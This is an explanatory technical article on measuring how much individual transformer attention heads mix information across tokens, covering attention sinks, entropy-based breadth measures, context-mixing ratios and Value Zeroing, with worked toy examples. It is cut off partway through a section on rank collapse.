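# Over-mixing and under-mixing attention heads in transformers: measuring, sorting and selectively correcting them

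## Attention heads, attention sinks and what mixing means

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. A transformer language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, and its layers update these vectors in sequence. Much of each layer processes tokens separately, but attention carries content from some positions in the text to others. Attention heads do this, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of them.

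Mixing is the transfer of information between token positions by attention. Heads differ in how many tokens they draw on at once, from one or two to many, and in how much they write into the token being updated, from almost nothing to a great deal. An over-mixing head mixes more than its function needs, and an under-mixing head mixes less. Both definitions depend on knowing what a head's function needs.

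The vector that a token carries through the layers is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum of the token's starting vector and everything that the layers so far have added. All computation happens in the layers, which read from the stream and add their results back to it. Without attention, each token's stream would depend on that token alone, and the model could learn at most which words tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

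Heads in the same layer work in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues, who used eight heads per layer, defined the layer's output as the heads' results concatenated and multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products. Each head therefore makes a separate contribution to the layer's output. An engineer can change one head without altering what the other heads in the layer compute, although later layers receive the changed sum.

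### One head, one step

This example uses a three-token text: a beginning-of-sequence marker (BOS), which many models place before any input, followed by "Anna" and "sleeps". It follows one head as it updates "sleeps".

The head has three learned matrices that turn each token's stream into three shorter vectors. The query belongs to the token under update and the keys belong to the tokens it may draw on. A query and a key that point the same way produce a high score. The value is the content a token supplies if the head draws on it. With queries and keys of $d$ numbers each, the score between position $i$ and position $j$ is

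$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Attention divides by $\sqrt{d}$ because products of long vectors grow large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the next operation into a range where training barely changes the weights. If $d = 4$ and the products for BOS, "Anna" and "sleeps" are 0, 4 and 2, the scores are 0, 2 and 1.

The next operation is the softmax. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

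$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here the three exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. They sum to one, as softmax weights always do. To "attend" to a token only means to put weight on it. The table gives these weights with invented value vectors, and a second set of scores for a case discussed below.

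| Token | Value vector | Score, active | Weight, active | Score, idle | Weight, idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | (0.1, 0) | 0 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.987 |
| Anna | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.007 |
| sleeps | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.007 |

In the active case, the head multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results to get (1.34, 0.91). An output matrix then converts this back to the width of the residual stream. If that matrix doesn't change the numbers and the stream at "sleeps" held (1, 3), adding the head's output brings it to (2.34, 3.91). Most of the change came from "Anna", so later layers can use the stream at the verb's position to get something about who is sleeping.

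A model learning to predict the next token must not have access to it, so a causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. "Anna" can attend to BOS and itself, while BOS can attend only to itself, always with weight one. The first position is unusual because every later token can attend to it and none of them can affect its vector.

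### Why weight collects on the first token

Softmax can't select none of the tokens, so when all the scores are equally low, the head still writes a broad average. The weights depend only on the differences between scores. If all three scores in the example fell to −5, each weight would be one third, and the head would write (0.70, 0.67), an equal blend of all three tokens, into "sleeps".

A head can also write almost nothing by giving a high score to a token whose value vector is close to zero. In the idle columns, BOS receives 98.7% of the weight and the head writes (0.11, 0.01), which barely changes the residual stream.

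Trained models routinely give a large share of attention to a token that contributes little content, usually the first. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such a token an attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They noticed the pattern while trying to run models on very long texts with limited memory. The obvious way to save memory is to store keys and values for only the most recent tokens. On a 65,000-token book, Llama-2-13B reached a perplexity of 5,158 when it stored only the latest 1,024 tokens (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better). When it stored the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the wording at the start of the book mattered very little. Dropping the first tokens had removed a large term from the denominator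 of the softmax, which increased the weights on all the other tokens.

*What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) had reported the same pattern earlier in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. Over half of the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 went to separator tokens. Heads with a recognisable function attended to these tokens where that function did not apply, and small changes to that attention barely affected the output. The paper tentatively interpreted this attention as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing.

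Attention sinks occur in both small and large models. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found them even in a model with 14 million parameters. In the small models they trained themselves, sinks appeared between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured almost 80% of the attention on BOS for a typical prompt in Llama 405B. In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token gets its high attention scores because its key vector, though short, points in nearly the same direction as most queries. Its value vector is also much shorter than average, as the no-op reading requires.

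That leaves open whether softmax makes sinks necessary or models merely learn them in training. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that they are necessary for one family of tasks, in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears and zero everywhere else. If ordinary tokens received much of the weight at a non-trigger position, the head would have to shrink their values to almost nothing to keep the output close to zero. It would then have nothing left to average when the trigger appeared. A single-layer model with small enough error must therefore put nearly all the weight on BOS at every non-trigger position. The result is weaker for models with several layers, where at least one layer must do so at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task without a sink by replacing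 the softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to one.

Real heads behave much like the one in the toy task. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS. In that head, the BOS value is the smallest and the apostrophe's is the largest. Ran-Milo points to a head in Llama 2-7B that shows varied attention on computer code but concentrates on the first token on encyclopedia text. Whether that head is "idle" depends on its input, so it is hard to give it one permanent label.

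Not every architecture depends on the first token as a sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compared a standard model with one that has a learned gate on its attention output, and the gated model put far less attention on the first token throughout training. Another remedy gives every head an artificial sink with a learned score. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested this and found that the artificial sink absorbed the spare weight in some heads, while the first token kept its role in others. Its developers left the feature out because it brought no consistent gain. Sinks also arise differently across models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sinks to three components, each of which is missing from some other model that still has sinks. A correction that works through one model's sink may therefore need fresh testing on another.

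### Drawing on many tokens and passing on a lot

"Mixing" can mean two things. Breadth is how many tokens share a head's attention, regardless of the size of the head's output. Transfer is how much information from other tokens the head writes into the current token's representation.

The apostrophe head shows that the breadth of a head's attention does not determine how much it writes. It puts nearly all its weight on one token both when it responds and when it rests, but it writes a lot in the first case and almost nothing in the second. A head that attends only to the current token is just as narrow and moves nothing between positions. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) notes that entropy, a standard measure of spread, cannot distinguish such patterns. The effect of a broad head also depends on the value vectors it averages. It can change a token considerably if they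 are long, but changes it little if they are short or cancel out.

A token contributes its attention weight multiplied by its transformed value vector. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the length of that product in BERT across 992 Wikipedia passages. Separator tokens received large weights but contributed little. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of the transformed value vector was −0.69 for these tokens, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. This supports the no-op reading more directly than the weights alone could.

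The artificial sink mentioned above separates the two quantities neatly. Give it a score $b$ and no value vector. The weight on a real token $t$ becomes

$$\tilde\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_k}} = \alpha_t \cdot g, \qquad g = \frac{\sum_k e^{s_k}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that adding such a sink is the same as running ordinary attention and multiplying the result by a number $g$ between zero and one. In the active example the exponentials summed to 11.11. If $e^b$ is also 11.11, then $g$ is one half. Every weight halves, so transfer drops and the head writes half as much. The relative shares of the real tokens don't change, so "Anna" still gets 2.7 times the weight of "sleeps". BOS has nearly the same effect when its value vector is close to zero. So a head with 90% of its weight on BOS looks extremely narrow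 over the whole row of weights, but may look broad over the 10% that carries content.

*Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms that are easily confused with over-mixing and under-mixing. "Attention overload" occurs when many tokens get considerable weight and their features blur together, which is close to excessive breadth. "Attention underload" occurs when no token is relevant but the weights must still sum to one. Underload differs from under-mixing because a head that has nothing relevant to draw on, and puts its weight on a sink, may be transferring the right amount.

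### Where the phrase comes from

"Over-mixing" usually describes a whole network. Barbero and colleagues use it for what happens when depth or long context makes the representations of different tokens too similar, and they argue that attention sinks limit this. *ZeroTuning* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which improves a trained model by rescaling its attention to the first token, applies the term to individual heads in an appendix. The appendix considers users with different amounts of computing power. For those with the most, the method sorts the heads and then "scales only the over-mixing or under-mixing heads".

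Han and colleagues sort heads by raising the first token's attention in one head at a time and checking accuracy on a task. They call a head "up-effective" if accuracy improves and "down-effective" otherwise, which by that wording includes heads where the change made no difference. This sorting measures the effect on accuracy, not mixing itself. Interpreting it as mixing is understandable, because more attention on the first token leaves less for the others, so an up-effective head may well have been mixing too much. But the head may also have been mixing the right amount while the change made up for a fault elsewhere in the model, and an accuracy score can't distinguish these two cases.

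It is also uncertain whether a single head is the right unit. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues present preliminary evidence from an 18-layer model that attention behaviours are spread over several heads. When they tied each learned feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction accuracy. They consider why models attend where they do to be the core open problem. Without an answer, it is hard to tell whether a particular head mixes more than its function needs.

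The first question is how to identify heads that mix too much or too little, since measures of breadth, transfer and the response to a change may each identify different heads. The second is whether treating only those heads works better than treating all heads alike.

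## Measuring how widely a head looks and how much it passes on

Breadth depends only on a head's attention weights, so anyone who can run a model can calculate it. Transfer also depends on the value vectors and on what the token's residual stream already contains. No measure of either quantity includes a standard for how much a head should mix.

The examples of breadth below use one row of weights, meaning the weights that one token puts on all the tokens it can attend to. The row covers five tokens, with 0.80 on BOS, which acts as the sink, and 0.05 on each of the other four.

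### Entropy and the effective number of tokens

The standard measure of breadth is the Shannon entropy of the row:

$$H(\alpha) = -\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln T$, when $T$ tokens share the weight equally. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In the example, the sink adds 0.18 and each of the other four tokens adds 0.15, for a total of 0.78 nats. Dividing by the five-token maximum of 1.61 nats gives a normalised entropy of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

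An effective number of tokens is easier to interpret, because it converts the row into a count. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, a method that gives each head its own positional settings, use a family of such counts, which they call the effective length:

$$\mathcal{E}_\beta(\alpha) = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_j^{\beta}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\beta}}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

They adapted it from importance sampling, a statistical technique that gives some samples more weight than others. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would give an equally precise estimate. With $\beta = 2$, the formula reduces to one divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, the squares add up to 0.65, so the effective number is 1.54.

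A lower $\beta$ gives small weights more influence on the count. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the count approaches $e^{H}$, which is 2.18 for this row. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the count approaches one divided by the largest weight, which is 1.25 here. An effective number is therefore hard to interpret without its $\beta$. Wang and colleagues use $\beta = 2$ to measure real heads, and the figures below use the same value unless otherwise noted.

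Now take out the sink and divide the remaining weights by their total, 0.20. Each of the four tokens has a weight of 0.25. The normalised entropy is 1 and the effective number is 4, so a head that seemed to draw on little more than one token is perfectly even over the tokens that carry content. The two results are consistent, because the entropy of the whole row splits exactly into two parts. If $s$ is the sink's share,

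$$H(\alpha) = \underbrace{-s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s)}_{\text{sink against the rest}} + (1-s)\,H(\text{rest})$$

In the example this is 0.50 + 0.20 × 1.39 = 0.78. Nearly two thirds of the entropy comes from the split between the sink and everything else, and the breadth over the content tokens is weighted by only 0.20. The effective number is even less sensitive to that breadth. It would fall only from 1.54 to 1.47 if the remaining 0.20 all went to one word instead of four.

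A whole-row reading of 1.5 can therefore come from a head that blends four words or one that picks out a single word. The renormalised figure separates these cases, but it leaves out how much weight the sink takes. When the sink takes 99% of the weight, the figure describes how the head divides the remaining 1%, which may not matter at all, so it makes sense only alongside the sink's share.

### Spread as a sign of a wrong answer

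The same sum of squared weights appears in HeadEntropy, a method for predicting whether a model has answered a question correctly. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method, which starts from the 2-Rényi entropy, $H_2 = -\ln \sum_j \alpha_j^2$. This entropy is the logarithm of the effective number at $\beta = 2$, and for the example row it is 0.43.

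Ostmeier and colleagues connect it to the Jacobian of the softmax, a matrix that lists how much each attention weight changes when each score changes slightly. The response of a weight to its own token's score is $\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)$. The sum of these responses is the trace of the matrix:

$$\operatorname{tr}(J) = \sum_j \alpha_j(1-\alpha_j) = 1 - \sum_j \alpha_j^2 = 1 - e^{-H_2}$$

In the example, the sink contributes 0.16 and the other tokens together contribute 0.19, so the trace is 0.35. A row with all its weight on one token has a trace of zero, since a slight change in the scores barely moves its weights. A row spread evenly over four tokens has a trace of 0.75.

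A head with a low trace would change little at the next training step. Ostmeier and colleagues hypothesise that training has "settled" such a head, and that an answer which relies on unsettled heads is less likely to have support in the training data. They tested the first part of this hypothesis on five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, using 1,000 trivia questions. For each interval between checkpoints, they picked the 10% of questions on which the probability of the right answer had risen most. In every interval, the trace on these questions fell below that on the middle 80%. The pooled change was only −0.0035, but it was too consistent to be chance. Questions on which the model had got worse showed no such pattern.

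HeadEntropy predicts correctness by averaging the trace over tokens and all heads, and treats a higher average as a sign of a wrong answer. Success is measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one; guessing gives 0.5. Over five models and five sets of questions, HeadEntropy averaged 0.736 without any training, with results ranging from 0.632 on fact verification to 0.879 on mathematics. The best competing score that also needed no training, another attention statistic, averaged 0.685, and asking the model how certain it was gave 0.655.

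The scores also depended heavily on the model. The three Qwen3 models reached 0.80 to 0.82, but Llama-3.1-8B reached only 0.536, barely better than guessing. Yet when Ostmeier and colleagues fitted a classifier with a separate coefficient for each of Llama's 1,024 heads, it scored 0.879 on trivia questions. The spread of individual heads in Llama evidently carried information that the equal average lost. One possible reason is that wide attention accompanies wrong answers in some heads and right answers in others. That would count against treating all heads alike, but a fitted classifier can also exploit peculiarities of one dataset. Across the models, such classifiers averaged 0.867 on the kind of questions they were trained on and about 0.74 on other kinds, no better than the equal average.

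Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a training step also depends on the size of the gradient that reaches a head, which they did not measure. A head that attends mostly to BOS, as a sink, has a low trace, just like a head that attends to the right word, so the average may partly reflect how many heads are idle. The trace also barely differs between broad heads, at 0.990 for 100 effective tokens and 0.997 for 300. Ostmeier and colleagues only observed the heads, so whether narrowing them would correct any answers remains unknown.

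### Longer texts and averaged maps

Suppose the example text grows from five tokens to 1,000, with BOS still receiving 0.80 of the attention and the remaining 0.20 spread evenly over the other 999 tokens.

| Measure | 5 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0.78 | 1.88 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Effective number, β near 1 | 2.18 | 6.57 |
| Effective number, β = 2 | 1.54 | 1.56 |

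Entropy more than doubles, normalised entropy nearly halves and the effective number at $\beta = 2$ hardly changes. A head can therefore "get broader in long contexts" on one measure but not on another. Normalised entropy can mislead in particular for a head that always splits its weight between two tokens, because the head's score falls from 0.43 to 0.10 over the same range.

Real heads respond very differently to text length. Wang and colleagues measured the effective length of heads in LLaMA-3-8B on 1,024 samples of educational web text. One head in the first layer had an effective length of a few hundred tokens, which grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text. A head in layer 29 had an effective length between 1 and 2 at every text length. They call this second head highly localised, but a head that kept its weight on BOS would also have an effective length near 1, so we can't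 conclude from this measurement that the head was finding a particular word.

Researchers usually want one number for a head and not one for every row. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* averages the entropy of all $T$ rows and calls the result the Mixing Score:

$$\text{Mixing Score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} H(\alpha_{i})$$

The paper's scores drop from 0.70–0.75 in the first few layers to 0.3–0.4 after them, and the paper describes high values as rows close to uniform. The printed formula doesn't divide by $\ln T$, but the plotted values are probably normalised, because 0.75 nats would correspond to about two effective tokens, too few to count as broad mixing. The paper doesn't specify whether they are, so comparing another model's raw entropies with them is risky.

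Normalising by $\ln T$ doesn't fully correct for text length in models with a causal mask. The third token can attend to only three tokens, so its entropy can't exceed $\ln 3$ however long the text is. A head that attends perfectly evenly in every row therefore averages 0.86 instead of 1 in a text of 1,000 tokens, and 0.59 in a text of five. Dividing each row's entropy by the logarithm of the number of tokens available to it, and leaving out the first row, removes this effect.

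Averaging a head's attention maps over many inputs and then taking the entropy of the average can introduce a different error. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, a study of a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Suppose a head puts all its weight on the second token in one text and on the fourth in another. Its entropy is zero both times, but the averaged map has a weight of one half on each token and an entropy of 0.69 nats, as if the head had divided its attention. Because entropy is concave, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. The correct order is to calculate the entropy of every row of every text and then average.

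This error could distort the selection of heads because it affects some more than others. If a head always attends to BOS, its map is the same each time, so averaging doesn't change its measured breadth. But a head that attends to a particular word wherever it occurs would appear broad, and an engineer looking for overly broad heads might then sharpen it when it was already sharp.

Gupta and colleagues also had to normalise entropy, because each head could attend to 4 positions in one of their datasets and 35 in the other. One head in layer 6 had a normalised entropy of 0.21 on both. This corresponds to 0.29 nats on the small dataset and 0.75 on the large one, or roughly 1.3 and 2.1 effective positions (with $\beta$ near 1). The head was equally selective relative to the number of positions available, but it drew on more positions in the larger dataset.

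### Telling a sink from other narrow patterns

Low entropy shows that one token dominates a row, but not which one. Heads that attend to BOS, to the previous token or to the current token all have entropy close to zero, although usually only the previous-token head moves much content between positions.

Entropy works along the rows of the attention map, and these patterns differ down its columns. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* therefore adds up the attention that each token receives from all rows. Dividing by the number of rows gives shares $c_j$ that sum to one, and the column-sum concentration is one minus their normalised entropy:

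$$c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \alpha_{ij}, \qquad C = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln T}\sum_j c_j \ln c_j$$

$C$ is close to 1 when most rows put their weight on the same token, and close to 0 when the tokens receive similar amounts of weight.

The paper's sink-versus-identity index is $B/(B+D)$, where $B$ is the average attention weight on BOS and $D$ is the average weight that tokens put on themselves. It approaches 1 for a BOS sink and 0 for a self-attending head. The sum $B+D$ is also needed because it measures how much of the head's attention these two patterns account for.

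The next table gives the values for four idealised heads on a text of 1,000 tokens. Row entropy is relative to the tokens available in each row, and $B$ and $D$ leave out the first row, where BOS can only attend to itself.

| Head | Row entropy | Column-sum concentration | B + D | Sink-versus-identity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on BOS | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All weight on itself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
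| All weight on the previous token | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | not informative |
| Even over all available tokens | 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

No single measure separates all four heads. Column-sum concentration isolates the sink but gives almost the same value for the self-attending and previous-token heads, which differ in $B+D$. The previous-token head and the even head both have low values of $C$ and $B+D$, but row entropy is low for the previous-token head and high for the even head. The even head's concentration isn't quite zero because more rows can attend to early tokens than to late ones.

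Column-sum concentration works even when we don't know in advance which token is the sink. The paper reports a head in Pythia 410M, a small language model, that had high concentration but put little weight on BOS, which suggests that it used a different token as its sink. Measuring only attention to BOS would have missed this head. The paper also considered a weighted sum of concentration and row entropy, which would have placed every head on one scale, but left it out as not very informative.

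### From attention weights to what a head writes

A measure of a head's attention pattern can't show whether the head matters to the result. For example, without training any weights themselves, Gupta and colleagues gave the finished table model a simple synthetic task in which the answer was $a \cdot b + c$. Two heads in its first layer were equally selective, with normalised entropies of about 0.22. Removing one shifted the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of any other head, while removing the other had almost no effect at that layer.

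Measures of how much a head passes on account for what the tokens contribute. Researchers often call this transfer "context mixing". The conference tutorial *Transformer-specific Interpretability* (Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) outlines how the methods developed. The first ones used raw attention weights, later ones also accounted for the value vectors, and the most recent included the other parts of the layer.

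The second step multiplies each token's attention weight by the length of its transformed value vector, as in the previous section. Suppose that in the five-token row the sink's transformed value has a length of 0.1 and the others have a length of 2. The sink contributes 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08, and each of the others contributes 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. The sink therefore contributes less than any other token, despite having sixteen times the weight. When the effective number is calculated from each token's share of the total contribution instead of its attention weight, it rises from 1.5 to 5.0.

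A head's transfer is the length of the combined vector, and adding up the separate lengths overstates it unless the vectors all point the same way. The four content vectors have a combined length of 0.40 in that case, 0.20 if they are at right angles to one another, and zero if they cancel out.

The value vectors also show whether a sink passes on content. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) examines vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. It distinguishes sinks whose values are close to zero, so that the head does nothing, from "broadcast" sinks, which have ordinary values and send the same content to many tokens. Both look like a single bright column in the attention map.

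Their reasoning about empty sinks gives a usable bound. Let a head put at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its weight on the sink and write an output no longer than $\delta$, and let $V$ be the length of its longest value vector. The sink's own value vector $v_s$ then satisfies

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

For $\delta = 0.1$ and $V = 2$, a nearly silent head with 99% of its weight on the sink must have a sink value no longer than 0.12, which is close to zero. With 80% of the weight on the sink, as in the example row, the bound is 0.63. The other tokens could then be cancelling out a substantial sink value, so that value has to be measured directly.

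Broadcast sinks show up instead in the rank of the matrix of the head's outputs. If every token takes nearly all its content from one source, all tokens receive close to a multiple of the same vector, and the matrix has a rank close to one. Fesser and colleagues measure this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. In DINOv2-G, a large image model, they found two groups of sinks. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and outputs of roughly rank one.

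Interventions supported the distinction. Setting an apparently empty sink's value to zero barely changed the model's final representations, but giving it an ordinary token's value disrupted them. The representations were also sensitive to removing a broadcast sink's contribution. These results show that a head that puts a large share of its weight on one token isn't necessarily idle. They don't show how common broadcast sinks are in language models, because they all come from image models, where tokens can attend in both directions.

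A broadcast sink also shows a limit of measuring transfer by length. A head that adds the same long vector to every token on every input has a high transfer value but passes on no information about the text. It also leaves the differences between tokens unchanged, so a high transfer value doesn't imply over-mixing in the sense of tokens becoming too similar.

### Comparing a head's output with what the token already holds

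Whether an output is large also depends on the vector to which the layer adds it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended their earlier work on value vectors to include this. They divide a token's new vector into a part from other tokens and a part from the token itself, which covers both its attention to itself and its existing residual stream. The context-mixing ratio compares the lengths of the two:

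$$r_i = \frac{\|\text{from other tokens}\|}{\|\text{from other tokens}\| + \|\text{from the token itself}\|}$$

The calculation also covers layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a vector to a standard range. Kobayashi and colleagues show that its effect divides exactly among the parts of a sum, so calculating the ratio requires no approximation.

They compared five ways of calculating the ratio. The table gives each method's average for BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages. It also shows the results of the first four methods for the "Anna sleeps" head from the previous section, at the verb's position, with its active weights and with its idle weights.

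| What the calculation includes | Active head | Idle head | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 76% | 99% | 97.1% |
| Weights and value vectors | 86% | 94% | 85.2% |
| Weights, with the residual stream assumed to count for half | 38% | 50% | 48.6% |
| Weights, value vectors and the actual residual stream | 31% | 3% | 22.3% |
| The same after layer normalisation | – | – | 18.8% |

The idle head gets a low score only when the calculation includes both the value vectors and the actual residual stream. The attention weights alone put it at 99%, because BOS counts as another token, however little it supplies. Including the value vectors but comparing only within the head still gives 94%. That proportion is correct, since the head's output comes mainly from BOS, but the output is close to zero.

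In an average layer of BERT-base, less than a fifth of a token's new vector came from other tokens, though judging by the attention weights, nearly all of it did. The average for RoBERTa-base, a related model, was 16.2%. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute these low shares partly to the value and output matrices, which they estimate shrink vectors to about 0.88 of their length in BERT-base. Attention also puts a lot of weight on tokens with short value vectors, and layer normalisation reduces the contribution of attention a little further.

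The ratios vary widely around these averages, from 1.3% to 61.3%. Much of the variation seems to reflect how much each token depends on its context. BERT is trained to predict hidden words, and in its middle and later layers the hidden positions had ratios of 19–30%, compared with 15–20% overall. The model has to infer hidden words from their surroundings, but it mostly has to preserve visible ones. In BERT-base, common words also took in proportionally more from their context than rare words did, though this did not hold in the smaller BERT models. A ratio of 25% could therefore be too high for one token and too low for another, even within the same layer.

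The ratio also varies with model size, averaging 37% in BERT-tiny and 15% in BERT-large, so a fixed threshold wouldn't carry over between models. The published figures are for whole layers, but because the heads' contributions are summed, the same calculation can isolate one head by keeping only its part of the sum from other tokens. The heads' separate lengths won't add up to the layer's figure, because their outputs may partly cancel.

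### Taking out one token's content

The mixing ratio stops before the feed-forward network, the part of the layer that processes each token separately after attention. That network can amplify or suppress what attention has written. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced a method called Value Zeroing that takes the whole layer into account. To find out how much token $i$ depends on token $j$, it runs the layer twice, once normally and once with the value vector of token $j$ set to zero in every head. It then measures the cosine distance between the two outputs for token $i$, which is zero if they point the same way:

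$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\,\neg j},\, \tilde{x}_i\big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the normal output and $\tilde{x}_i^{\,\neg j}$ is the output without the content of token $j$.

Value Zeroing removes only the token's content and leaves the queries, keys and attention weights unchanged. Deleting the token would also raise the weights on all the others, as happened when Xiao and colleagues dropped the first tokens of a long text. The result would then combine the effect of losing the token's content with the effect of redistributing its attention.

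In the "Anna sleeps" example without the feed-forward network, zeroing the value of "Anna" changes the verb's vector from (2.34, 3.91) to (1.01, 3.24), a cosine distance of 0.028. Zeroing the value of BOS gives a distance of about 0.000001. Cosine distance measures only changes in direction, so the method would miss content that only lengthened the verb's vector.

The paper evaluated the method on BERT with sentences in which one word determines another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the form of "do" depends on "pictures". With the verb hidden, BERT predicted it correctly 96% of the time, so it must have been using the word that determines the verb. A good measure of mixing should therefore give that word a high score.

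Raw attention weights gave the word a lower score than random numbers did. Including the value vectors improved the result considerably, but adding the residual stream and layer normalisation made the model appear to hardly use the word. In every layer, Value Zeroing gave the word a higher score than the other context-mixing measures did.

Two further tests were less decisive. One used a classifier to predict from each layer whether the hidden word was singular or plural. The classifier tended to do better at layers where Value Zeroing gave the determining word a higher score, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The correlation was 0.52 for weights combined with value vectors and 0.10 for raw weights. BERT-base has only twelve layers, so the gap between 0.65 and 0.52 is weak evidence in favor of Value Zeroing. The other test blanked out each input word in turn and measured how far the probability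 of the right answer fell. Value Zeroing's correlation with these falls was only 0.26, though still higher than 0.19 for weights combined with value vectors and −0.10 for raw weights. In a version of BERT with extra training on the task, Value Zeroing's correlation was 0.31.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* also criticises the mixing ratio of Kobayashi and colleagues. It argues that the residual stream dominates the ratio, and that this stream isn't purely the token's own because earlier layers have already mixed context into it. The criticism is right about the model as a whole, because adding a fifth from other tokens in each of twelve layers can amount to a great deal of mixing. It is weaker for a single layer or head, where the question is how much that component adds to what was already there. The ratio is better suited to measuring how much a layer brings in from other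 tokens, and Value Zeroing to showing which tokens the layer depends on.

Applying Value Zeroing to individual heads would mean zeroing the value in one head at a time. This is a simple change, but the paper's tests all used the version that zeroes the value in every head at once. A single-head result would also depend on the other heads, because the feed-forward network acts on their combined output.

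### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How concentrated is the whole row? | Entropy, or the effective number with its β | Whether the weight is on a sink, on the token itself or on a relevant word |
| How selective is the head, given the number of tokens available? | Entropy divided by the logarithm of that number | Whether the head uses more tokens as the text grows |
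| How evenly does the head draw on content tokens? | Breadth without the sink, together with the sink's share | Whether the remaining weight has any effect |
| Do many tokens attend to the same place? | Column-sum concentration | Whether the other heads attend to themselves or to the previous token |
| Does the head rest on BOS or on the current token? | Sink-versus-identity index, together with B + D | What a head with a low B + D is doing |
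| How easily would a change in the scores move the weights? | Trace of the softmax Jacobian | Whether training or an intervention would make that change |
| Does the sink supply content? | Length of its value vector and stable rank of the output | Whether the content differs between inputs |
| How much comes from other tokens, compared with what the token already holds? | Context-mixing ratio | What the feed-forward network does with it, and how much context the token held before |
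| Which tokens does the layer's output depend on? | Value Zeroing | The part played by each head, unless applied to one head at a time |

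## When a head mixes too much or too little

Whether an effective number of 40 tokens is too high depends on the standard. Researchers have used four: the health of the whole network, the stability of training, the head's function, and the model's accuracy on a task. The same head can meet one standard and fail another. The definition of an over-mixing head refers only to the head's function, which is usually the hardest of the four to establish.

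### How mixing can destroy information

Attention averages vectors, and repeated averaging makes them more alike. Suppose two tokens hold the numbers 0 and 8, and each layer gives a token three quarters of its own value and one quarter of the other's. The values become 2 and 6, then 3 and 5, then 3.5 and 4.5, so the gap halves at every layer. The end point, where all tokens hold the same vector, is called rank collapse. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) compares this process to stirring dollops of paint until only one colour remains.

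Barbero and colleagues measure how far the tokens are from this state by their distance from the average token:

$$\mu(V) = \Big\| V - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top} V \Big\|_F$$

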